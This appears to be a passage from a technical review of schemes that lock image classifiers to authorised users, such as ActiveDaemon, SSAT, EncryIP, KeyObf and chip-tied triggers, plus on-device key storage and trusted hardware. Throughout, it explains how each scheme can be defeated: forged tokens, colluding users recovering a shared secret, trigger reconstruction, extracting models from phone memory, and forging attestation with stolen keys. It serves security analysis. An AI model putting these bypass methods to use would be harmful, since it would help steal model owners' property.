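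*CHIP* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with passports. Five users each had their own version of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. With its own passport, each version worked about as well as an unprotected model, but accuracy fell below 21% with a passport the owner had issued to another user.

Giving each user a separate model limits the damage if only a key leaks. But a dishonest user can pass on the model and the key together, and an owner with 1,000 users has to produce, store and deliver 1,000 models. Most schemes for many users therefore try to serve everyone with one model.

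### ActiveDaemon: an identity hidden in noise

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveDaemon*, trained a single classifier that accepts pictures from many users. Each user has an identity string of 64 bits, enough for eight characters. Processing a picture takes four steps:

1. A program adds 63 check bits to the string. These later allow a decoder to repair up to 10 wrong bits.
2. A network layer turns the 127 bits into a 64 × 64 grid with three channels. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and stacks it on the picture's three colour channels.
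3. An encoder network turns the six channels into faint noise G(x, s), where x is the picture and s is the string.
4. The program blends the noise into the picture, with λ setting its strength:

t(x, s) = (1 − λ) · x + λ · G(x, s)

The noise, which Ren and colleagues call a token, depends on both the picture and the string. The decoder reads the string back from the processed picture. The researchers train the encoder and decoder together, penalising wrongly decoded bits and visible changes to the picture.

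The classifier then learns from pictures, about a fifth of which carry tokens made from random strings and keep their correct labels. The others are raw or have ordinary noise added, and they all get the same label regardless of what they show.

| Dataset | Unprotected | With a token | Raw images | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.41% | 92.36% | 11.30% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.79% | 72.91% | 2.33% | 1% |
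| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.67% | 96.04% | 2.89% | about 2% |
| ImageNet (400 classes) | 76.73% | 75.39% | 1.91% | 0.25% |

Authorised users lose between 0.88 and 2.63 percentage points of accuracy. The last figure for raw images is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 0.24%, which would be no better than guessing.

Ren and colleagues also tried labelling each raw image with the next class in the list. This lowered accuracy on raw CIFAR-10 images to 2.38%, but they advise against it because accuracy below random guessing can reveal the right class.

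The encoder is small, with 2 million weights, but processing one 400 × 400 picture takes 10.3 billion operations, nearly as many as Ren and colleagues report for ResNet-152, a large classifier.

### How many users?

Ren and colleagues put the capacity of one model at 36⁸ users, or about 2.8 trillion, and compare this with capacities of 1 and 252 for two earlier schemes, M-LOCK and ADIP. Their figure is the number of eight-character strings that can be made from 26 letters and ten digits. Using all 64 bits freely would allow 2⁶⁴ strings, or about 18 quintillion.

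*Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ADIP, in which the owner trains a model to respond to several hidden patterns and gives each user a different group of them. The figure probably comes from the 252 ways to choose five patterns from ten.

All these numbers, including the trillions, are calculated counts of possible identities, not of users tested. Ren and colleagues mention experiments "for thousands of users" but report results for 18 random strings, with which authorised users lost between 0.97 and 1.92 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. The classifier learned from many random strings, so there is no particular reason to expect failures, but 18 successes show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 15% of strings fail.

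The decoder read between 98.5% and 99.9% of the bits correctly. Tracing a user requires recovering the whole string, and the paper doesn't make clear whether these figures were measured before or after error correction. If they were measured before, the check bits should fix nearly every string. But if they were measured afterward and bit errors are independent, a rate of 98.5% would leave only about 38% of 64-bit strings free of errors.

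### Forging a token

Ren and colleagues tested several ways of making a token without the encoder. Random noise gave accuracies close to guessing, as did moving a genuine token from one picture to another (12.54% on CIFAR-10 and 0.27% on ImageNet). The simple subtraction that defeats a fixed pattern therefore fails here. Attackers who had up to 60% of the correct token's pixels reached about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet.

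An attacker with the original training data did much better by working backwards from the model to find noise that raised its accuracy. The best result was 47.66% accuracy on ImageNet, about 190 times the rate for random guessing and more than 60% of what authorised users get, though Ren and colleagues count this as resisting the attack.

In another test, an attacker without tokens sent 2,500 queries and trained a substitute model on the answers. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 9.74%, compared with 89.16% when the original model was unprotected. The test doesn't cover a dishonest customer, who could send pictures with valid tokens and record the correct answers.

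ActiveDaemon does not test retraining the stolen model on raw images with correct labels, the attack that removed Yan's lock with 50 labels. Its retraining tests used other datasets. Xu and colleagues argue that this kind of training mainly changes the last layers, which would leave ActiveDaemon with the same weakness as Yan's lock.

### The secret that all users share

ActiveDaemon gives users different strings but the same encoder. The classifier has to accept strings that were not in its training data, because otherwise the owner would need to retrain it for every new customer. It can't distinguish the strings the owner issued from any others, so anyone with the encoder can invent a string, produce a token from it and get correct answers. Ren and colleagues did not test this as an attack, but their test with 18 random strings shows that it would work.

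The encoder is thus the real key, and 1,000 users share it. By the calculation above, the chance that it leaks within a year is again 63%. A leaked encoder doesn't reveal who leaked it either, since every copy is the same. Worse, a dishonest user could enter another customer's string and make that customer look responsible. Ren and colleagues leave theft by former staff and legitimate users to future work.

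An attacker might not even need the owner's encoder. In one experiment, tokens from an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 unlocked an ImageNet classifier, though accuracy fell by 2.45 points instead of 1.2. Ren and colleagues present this as a convenience, because users can keep one encoder for several tasks. It is unclear from the description whether they retrained the classifier for each encoder. If they didn't, an attacker could perhaps train a working encoder with the published code and public pictures, so an owner should check this before relying on the scheme.

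The owner could keep the encoder on a server and process pictures there after an ordinary login. Users then couldn't forge tokens. But the owner would be telling users apart by their logins, and the tokens would protect only against theft of the classifier.

### Tracing the leak

*SSAT* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives each user their own version of the encoder, which hides that user's identifying string in every picture it processes. The noise and the training otherwise work much as in ActiveDaemon. Accuracy was 97.67% for authorised users and 1.00% for others, and the owner identified the user every time on two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of faces. The 1.00% is weak evidence of protection because SSAT's wrong labels follow a rule that an attacker can undo.

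A user of SSAT doesn't type in a string, so impersonating someone else takes more effort. *Turn Passive to Active* argues that users can't forge an identity because they can't see their own, but it also says the owner can set the encoder to embed any string. If the string is stored as a separate setting, a user who examines the program could change it, and by Kerckhoffs's principle the owner should assume that someone will.

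If a leaked encoder turns up, the owner can run a picture through it to identify the user who received the encoder. The owner can also identify users from the pictures they send to the service. But if a thief runs the classifier on a private computer, the owner receives no pictures from which to identify a user.

Users who work together are harder to trace. Two ADIP users with different groups of five patterns have at least six patterns between them, from which they can make six groups of five, including four that belong to other people. *BlackCATT* (2026) examined a related problem in federated learning, where several data owners train a model together and each receives a marked copy. Simple marks identified a lone leaker about as well as the paper's own method, but failed when several owners averaged the weights of their copies and leaked the result.

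*ZK-Trace* (2026) uses a code designed to survive such cooperation, but acknowledges that the mark can't distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the recipient, because the server has every copy it issues. SSAT's owner likewise makes every user's encoder. A match gives the owner a place to start an investigation, but an accused customer can reply that the owner's staff leaked the encoder.

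### Encrypting the answers

Public-key cryptography can keep users' secrets out of the model. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only someone with a matching secret key can decrypt it. *EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the classifier's answers instead of its inputs, with one public key and a different secret key for each user.

The arithmetic takes place in a group, here a set of q elements that the program can multiply and divide without leaving the set. The owner picks an element g and two secret numbers, t and s. User j's secret key is a pair of numbers (aⱼ, bⱼ) that satisfies

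aⱼ + t · bⱼ = s (mod q)

With t = 3, s = 7 and q = 11, for example, (1, 2) and (4, 1) are both valid keys. The public key contains g, g₂ = gᵗ and h = gˢ. To encrypt a class label m, the owner picks a random number r and writes down three elements:

(gʳ, g₂ʳ, hʳ · m)

A user raises the first element to the power a and the second to the power b. Multiplying the results gives g to the power r(a + tb), which equals hʳ. Dividing the third element by this gives m. Every valid key gives the same answer because a + tb is the same for all of them.

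The owner encrypts each class label once, as three elements, and trains the network to output those elements in place of the label. A final step outside the network replaces them with a fresh encryption of the same label, so the output keeps changing. With the right key, a ResNet-18 lost 0.43 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.53 on ImageNet. With a wrong key, accuracy was below 1% on all four datasets.

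To trace users, the owner makes a faulty encryption, with different random numbers in the first two elements. The terms then no longer cancel, and what remains depends on b, so each user's key gives a different answer. The owner trains the network to output this faulty encryption for one special picture. If a suspicious service appears, the owner sends it that picture and checks which user's answer it returns. For ResNet-18, this method identified the right user in 97% of trials on CIFAR-100 and in all trials on the other datasets.

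The numbers in these experiments are far too small for security. Mu and colleagues set q to the smallest prime at or above the number of classes, which is 11 for CIFAR-10 and 1,009 for ImageNet. An attacker with the public key can try every value of s until gˢ equals h, and (s, 0) is then a working key. Their security proof assumes that this search is infeasible. Each user also needs a different b, so a model can have at most q users, which is 11 for CIFAR-10.

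Increasing q is not easy. The network has one output for every element in each of the three places, or 3q outputs. Secure groups have around 2²⁵⁶ elements, so the owner would have to encode the labels differently, probably in a form that is harder to learn.

Mu and colleagues assume that users don't cooperate, and the equation shows why. Two users can subtract one key's equation from the other's to find the secret t:

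t = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₂ − b₁)

For the keys above, this is (1 − 4) / (1 − 2) = 3. The pair can then calculate s and make valid keys that belong to nobody or to an innocent user.

A thief who has the weights doesn't need any of this, because without the final step the network gives the same three elements for every picture of a given class. It is then an ordinary classifier with renamed labels, and a few labelled pictures of each class would be enough to match the new labels to the classes. Mu and colleagues did not test this attack. They report that retraining leaves the protection intact, but they retrained with the encrypted labels, which a thief has no reason to do.

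### Checking a signature beside the model

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses digital signatures. A user signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature but can't produce one. A system that stores only verification keys has no user secrets to steal.

The system has an ordinary classifier and a separate verifier. The user submits a signing key with a batch of pictures. The program turns a small corner of the first picture into a message, signs it with that key and passes the signature to the verifier. If the signature is valid, the user gets the classifier's answers. If not, the program swaps each top answer with a class chosen by a keyed hash, a calculation whose results are unpredictable without its key.

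With a valid key, accuracy was 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet, the same as without protection. With an invalid key, it fell to 9.91% and 0.09%. To test tracing, Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 users, each with a copy of the model that gave its own set of answers to 100 test pictures. Every copy matched its own set perfectly and matched any other user's set at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

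If users submit their signing keys, whoever runs the model can copy the keys, which removes much of the benefit of signatures. Users could instead sign on their own computers and send only the signature.

The larger problem is that the classifier works without the verifier, so a thief with the files can delete the verifier and use the classifier at full accuracy. Ngo and colleagues state that their applications strictly require black-box access, meaning users can send queries but can't see or change the program. Under that condition, the owner could use a conventional login instead of the verifier.

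### One key in many envelopes

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights depend on something in the user's credential, so that deleting the check isn't enough. The scheme, KeyObf, multiplies the output of chosen layers by secret numbers α between 0.1 and 0.4. A later layer has to multiply by 1/α to undo this. The owner splits 1/α into two factors, one stored in the model and one kept secret. If α is 0.2, for instance, 1/α is 5, which could be split into a stored factor of 0.2 and a secret factor of 25.

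The owner encrypts the same list of secret factors separately for each user, with a key calculated from a master key and the user's name. Adding a user requires one more encryption but no change to the model. Across six networks, accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 71.38%, compared with 71.39% without protection. Average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, almost entirely because of other measures that disguise the model. When Song and colleagues bypassed the credential check, the model gave invalid answers, but a version without the secret factors still worked normally.

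They also tested whether an attacker could find the factors by trial and error, using 100 labelled pictures and 2,000 attempts. With one secret factor for each of ten positions in a ResNet-56, the search succeeded in all three trials and restored 68.2% accuracy on average. With a separate factor for each of 352 channels, accuracy never rose above 2.9%.

The second result may overstate the protection. All channels at one position share the same α, so each channel's stored and secret factors have the same product. Suppose two channels store 0.2 and 0.125. If the product is 5, the secret factors must be 25 and 40. An attacker who can read the stored factors therefore has only ten unknown numbers to find, as in the search that succeeded. Some of KeyObf's added layers contain only these stored factors, but others merge them with ordinary weights, which makes them harder to read. Song and colleagues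 did not test this attack.

Every user's credential also decrypts to the same list. A dishonest user can copy the list from memory and publish it, and nothing in the list identifies who leaked it. KeyObf gives each user a separate envelope, but every envelope contains the same key.

### Cutting off one user

Revocation is fairly simple when the model runs on the owner's server. ActiveDaemon's server decodes the string in each picture, looks it up in a database and refuses anyone whose access has ended. A revoked user who still has the encoder could guess other customers' strings, so the owner should assign random strings instead of account names. With 1,000 customers and random 64-bit strings, about one guess in 18 quadrillion would succeed.

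Ren and colleagues also suggest running the model on devices without an internet connection. An offline copy can't receive notice that the owner has revoked a user, and its classifier accepts every string anyway. The owner could install the decoder and a list of blocked strings beside the model, but the user could delete the list or switch to a string that isn't on it. Ren and colleagues don't test revocation in either setting.

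The other schemes don't solve the problem of revoking keys. In EncryIP, every secret key satisfies the same equation, so the owner can't disable one without replacing the rest. Song and colleagues leave revocation to future work. With a separate model for each user, the owner can stop sending updates to one customer without affecting anyone else, but that customer's existing copy keeps working. An expiry date would help only if the user couldn't alter the clock or the program that checks the date, which requires protected hardware on the user's device.

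## Keeping the key secret on a device

When the model runs on a customer's machine, the key needs protected hardware, just as an expiry date does. The program transforms every input before making a prediction, so a usable copy of the key has to be in memory each time. Whoever controls the machine can search its files, watch the program run and read its memory. Encrypting the stored key doesn't solve this, because the program then needs a second key to decrypt the first, and that key needs protection too. Security on a phone or laptop normally protects the owner from outsiders, so it may not stop an owner who is trying to steal the model.

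### Models taken from phone apps

Studies of phone apps show how often such a search succeeds. The researchers looked for models rather than input keys, but an app would store both in the same places. An early study, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018), extracted 176 models from 71 apps, mainly by unpacking the installation files.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Encrypted files look like random noise, so the researchers measured the randomness of each model file to see which ones were encrypted. In 602 of the apps (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone could copy them from the installation package.

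Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted versions. They report that this worked for 66% of the apps. Many developers use the same models, so 18 of the extracted models affected 347 apps. Some model owners had encrypted a model several times, or encrypted the program code as well, but the phone still had to decrypt the model to run it. The researchers deliberately kept their tools simple, so a skilled attacker could probably do better.

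*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research since then and described the same weakness in commercial products. Apple's Core ML and Samsung's Knox both encrypt model files, then decrypt them into memory, where they work like any other model. The review also cites apps that packaged the decryption key with the encrypted model.

Copying models from memory is hard to automate because many apps require registration before running the model, and the attacker has to know how the software arranges a model in memory. Nayan and colleagues therefore consider encryption highly effective against mass copying. The difficulty of automation matters less to a thief who wants one valuable model, since they have to succeed only once.

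If an app used a pixel-shuffling model, the thief would find the key in the same memory as the weights. A thief who couldn't recognise the key there could still find it with a pair attack. A key kept in ordinary memory therefore protects the model mainly against people who copy the model file without running or examining the app.

### A trigger tied to one chip

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) proposes a key that the device produces instead of storing. The device uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose response to a given signal depends on tiny manufacturing differences. Two chips of the same design therefore respond differently, and nobody can build a chip that responds like another. The response determines the colours of a 3 × 3 pixel patch, called the trigger, which the program places on every image.

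The researchers describe this hardware but ran their experiments on ordinary servers, and they report no test with a trigger from a real chip. The responses of real circuits of this kind also vary slightly with temperature, so a product would need error correction.

The owner trains the model on two sets of images. One has the trigger and the correct labels, and the other has no trigger and random wrong labels. For a batch of N images, the loss is

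E = (1/N) · [Σ −log q(y | t(x)) + λ · Σ −log q(r | x)]

The first sum covers the images with the trigger, where y is the correct label. The second covers the raw images, where r is a wrong label that the owner picks at random. The second sum has weight λ.

These results are for ResNet-18. "Hardened" means a second version of the model, described below, and "attack" means a trigger that the researchers reconstructed from the model.

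| Dataset | Unprotected | With trigger | Raw | Attack | Hardened: with trigger | Hardened: raw | Hardened: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.35% | 69.90% | 13.74% | 68.41% | – | – | – |
| GTSRB | 99.06% | 98.55% | 9.40% | 97.62% | 62.75% | 14.64% | 14.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 56.27% | 53.03% | 5.76% | 14.10% | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |

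Authorised users lose almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 6.45 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on raw images is nearly 14 times chance.

The 6.02% accuracy on raw CIFAR-10 images is below the 10% expected from guessing because the second sum in the loss is smallest when the correct class has a probability of zero and each of the other nine has one-ninth. A thief could then look for the least likely class, as with Chen and Wu's models, but the researchers did not test this. They estimate that the network's last features carry only about 0.1 bits of information about the class of a raw image, while identifying one class out of ten takes 3.3 bits. If that estimate is right, the thief would gain little.

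### Reconstructing the trigger

The researchers first tried two standard tools for finding hidden triggers in neural networks. These restored at most 36.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both tools look for a pattern that makes the model give every image the same label, whereas this trigger makes the model give each image its correct label.

They then wrote an attack specifically for this lock. It starts with an arbitrary pattern and improves its colours, position and size step by step, using the model's weights and labelled images. On CIFAR-10 this restored accuracy to 94.26% (91.84% according to the paper's text), as high as authorised users get. Neither Wu and Chen nor MaungMaung and Kiya tried this kind of attack on their own schemes.

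To stop the attack, the researchers hardened the model with randomised smoothing. The owner adds random noise of strength σ to every training image. For each prediction, the program makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the winning class has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, then no change to the input shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

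can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.15. Any pattern shorter than 1.15 therefore leaves the model's wrong answer to a raw image unchanged.

This guarantee can't exclude other patterns as long as the genuine trigger, which must be longer than R because it has to change the model's answer. A patch of nine colour pixels has 27 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it can change an image by up to √27, or about 5.2. The researchers report accuracy under their own attack but no values of R for the test images, so the results don't show which patterns the guarantee rules out.

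In the experiments, the attack stopped working on the hardened models. (The paper's introduction gives 9.25% accuracy for the attack on CIFAR-10, while its results table gives 14.18%.) But the attack favours small patterns, which smoothing blocks best. An attacker could allow larger patterns and optimise them over many noisy copies. Authorised users still get 78.48% accuracy, so at least one pattern works.

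Hardening also reduces accuracy for authorised users and requires more computation. Authorised users of the hardened CIFAR-10 model get nearly four times as many wrong answers as they would with an unprotected one. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardened model is only about six percentage points more accurate with the trigger than without it. Each prediction requires a full run of the network for every noisy copy.

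The retraining test used only 100 images and ten passes, on a version trained with an extra penalty for correct answers on raw images. Accuracy on raw images fell from 0.55% to 0.15%, so retraining did not help the thief. This is weak evidence because the test used so few images and passes, and MaungMaung and Kiya's attacker needed far more than 100 images.

The threat model assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model but not the device. This covers a stranger who steals the file, but not a customer, who has both. Although the chip cannot be cloned, anyone who can read the device's memory can copy the nine pixels the chip produces and use them to unlock the model on any other computer. Tying the trigger to a chip also means that each device needs its own trained model, and a customer whose chip fails needs a new model.

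### When the check is bypassed

KeyObf uses secret factors to correct the outputs of chosen layers and doesn't depend on special hardware. Song and colleagues assume that an attacker can bypass the credential check, since the program runs on someone else's machine. The encrypted credential that contains the factors can be an ordinary file, but the 256-bit key that decrypts it should be kept in the device's secure key storage.

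Bypassing the check doesn't restore correct answers, but a tool that monitors the running program could still extract 48.9% of the weights. It extracted the same share from a version whose weights did not depend on the credential, so the secret factors protect the model's function but don't hide more of its weights. The tool extracted 97.76% of the weights from a model disguised with an earlier method, ModelObfuscator. Song and colleagues did not test whether a thief could repair the model by retraining the recovered weights.

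An attacker also needs only approximate values for the factors, as with many image keys. In one arrangement, a ResNet-56 kept at least 90% of its normal accuracy when all the factors were wrong by as much as 20% in the same direction. Placing the multiplications on the network's main path reduced this tolerance to between −4.8% and +3.2%.

Even if the user's key is stored securely, a dishonest customer can copy the factors once the program has decrypted them into ordinary memory. The threat model excludes customers who share their keys, and Song and colleagues leave protecting the factors during use to future work.

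### Releasing a key to trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is meant to protect a key while a program is using it. On many phones, a processor feature called TrustZone separates a "normal world", where apps run, from a "secure world" for a few small trusted programs. Software in the normal world can't read the secure world's memory. Server processors from Intel and AMD offer similar protection for whole virtual machines, and Nvidia offers it for its AI processors.

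The owner doesn't have to install the key at the factory. Attestation allows a server to send it later, in four steps:

1. The device loads the trusted program, and the hardware computes a hash of it, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program creates a new pair of public and secret encryption keys. The hardware signs the hash and the public key with its attestation key, which only genuine hardware should have.
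3. The owner's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. If both are correct, the server encrypts the model's key with the public key and sends it. Only the trusted program can decrypt it.

The server can refuse to send the key to an altered program or to a customer whose access has been revoked. A customer who already has the key keeps it until the trusted program deletes it, so revocation works best if the program must request the key again at regular intervals.

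Phones typically have about 10 MB of secure memory available, according to Wang and colleagues. The table shows how much space different secrets need, at one byte per position in the tile shuffle and four bytes per weight.

| Secret | Numbers to store | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle of a 4 × 4 colour tile | 48 | 48 bytes |
| Chen and Wu's generator for greyscale images | About 430 | 1.7 KB |
| ActiveDaemon's encoder | 2 million | 8 MB |
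| ADALOC's key, 5% of a 60-million-weight network | 3 million | 12 MB |
| ModelLock's image editor | About 1 billion | 4 GB |

A shuffle key is small enough to fit in any secure area, but ADALOC's key for a network as large as ResNet-152 does not fit in 10 MB. Storing each weight in two bytes would halve the key to 6 MB but might reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that the positions of the missing weights can stay in ordinary memory, because the zeros in the locked file reveal them anyway. The secure area also needs room for its program and intermediate results, so even ActiveDaemon's encoder would barely fit. Trusted hardware also usually runs models slowly, as Nayan and colleagues note.

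### The processed image can reveal the key

Because the key is small, a phone's secure area can hold it and use it to shuffle each image. The network then processes the shuffled image at full speed on the phone's ordinary processor. The key never leaves the secure area, but the shuffled image does. A customer who controls the ordinary memory can read both the original image and the shuffled version, and one well-chosen image is enough to reveal the key.

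The customer can therefore calculate the key even though the secure area prevents them from reading it. A sealed camera like the one Wu and Chen proposed would hide the original image from the customer, but most apps have to accept photographs already on the phone.

The owner could also move the network's first layer into the secure area and release only that layer's output. For a vision transformer, this layer takes about 2.4 MB, which would fit. But the layer only multiplies and adds, so the customer can work out an equivalent layer from its inputs and outputs. Each output number depends on 769 unknowns (768 weights and one constant). A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches, each giving one equation, so four sufficiently varied images give 784 equations, which is enough to solve for the unknowns. If the output also includes the numbers that mark each patch's position, the customer would need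 a fifth image. With the equivalent layer, the customer can run the model on raw images without the key.

Protecting more layers makes this calculation harder but takes more secure memory and time. Nayan and colleagues describe systems that run only selected layers in the secure world, and warn that the data passing between the two worlds can reveal information about the model. Running the whole network in the secure world would avoid this exchange, but a ResNet-50 has 100 MB of weights, about ten times the secure memory of a typical phone.

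### Stolen attestation keys

Servers have enough protected memory for large models, but attacks published in 2025 and 2026 weakened the attestation that key release depends on. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with DDR5 memory, the current type. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. According to SecurityWeek, the device costs less than $1,000 to build. Two earlier attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on older DDR4 memory.

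Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the researchers built a dictionary matching encrypted values with their originals, so they did not have to break the cipher. This method works for data with few possible values. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The researchers also used stolen keys to make AI programs pass Nvidia's attestation while running without protection. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

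A stolen attestation key defeats the third step of key release. The attacker can sign a statement that an approved program is running on genuine hardware, then run a different program on an ordinary computer. Because the signature is valid, the owner's server sends the model's key. If the server accepts any genuine processor, the attacker can use an attestation key stolen from any such processor and doesn't have to break into a customer's machine. Accepting only processors that the owner has registered would reduce this risk.

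Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to CCStartup's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). AMD sometimes makes exceptions. In December 2025, it released fixes as an extra precaution against another attack that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

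Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a large data centre with guards and locked rooms. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that the guarantee then depends entirely on that physical security, since an intruder or dishonest employee would need only about 15 minutes to carry out an attack. When a customer runs the model in its own server room, the manufacturers' guarantee excludes physical attacks by the customer, whom the model's owner wants to guard against. The demonstrated attacks were on server processors, so they don't show whether phones are vulnerable in the same way.

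Some attacks don't require physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) breaks AMD's protection for virtual machines using software alone. A malicious operator changes how data moves between parts of the processor, so the processor's security component sets up the system incorrectly. The operator can then read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. Model owners who rent servers use this hardware mainly for protection from the server's operator.

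### What a keyed input adds

Deployed systems mostly protect the model file and the machine that runs it. The industry-maintained tools in the review by Nayan and colleagues encrypt model files, disguise them or convert them into program code. As the review describes them, none uses a key to shuffle or otherwise alter the user's data. The closest is MindSpore, which can disguise a model so that it gives meaningless answers to an app that isn't set up for the disguise. MMGuard, a research tool, adds an input for a secret token, and the model works incorrectly without the token.

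On servers, owners can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to attested hardware. Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models in protected areas of the company's own AI processors, according to Wang and colleagues. As long as the hardware works as intended, an outsider can't copy the weights or the key, so a keyed input adds no protection. An attacker who can read the protected memory gets both the weights and any shuffle key stored there.

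A keyed input helps when usable weights leak from a place where the key isn't stored. An engineer might copy them from a test server, or a company might lose an unencrypted backup. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues describe their lock as a second layer alongside trusted hardware. The owner would have to store the input key separately from the weights and give it only to the system that processes the inputs.

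Encrypting backups and test copies would prevent many of the same leaks with a much stronger cipher and no loss of accuracy. A keyed input is still useful when someone needs the decrypted weights but not the key. Even then, it may only delay a thief who has enough labelled data to retrain the model.
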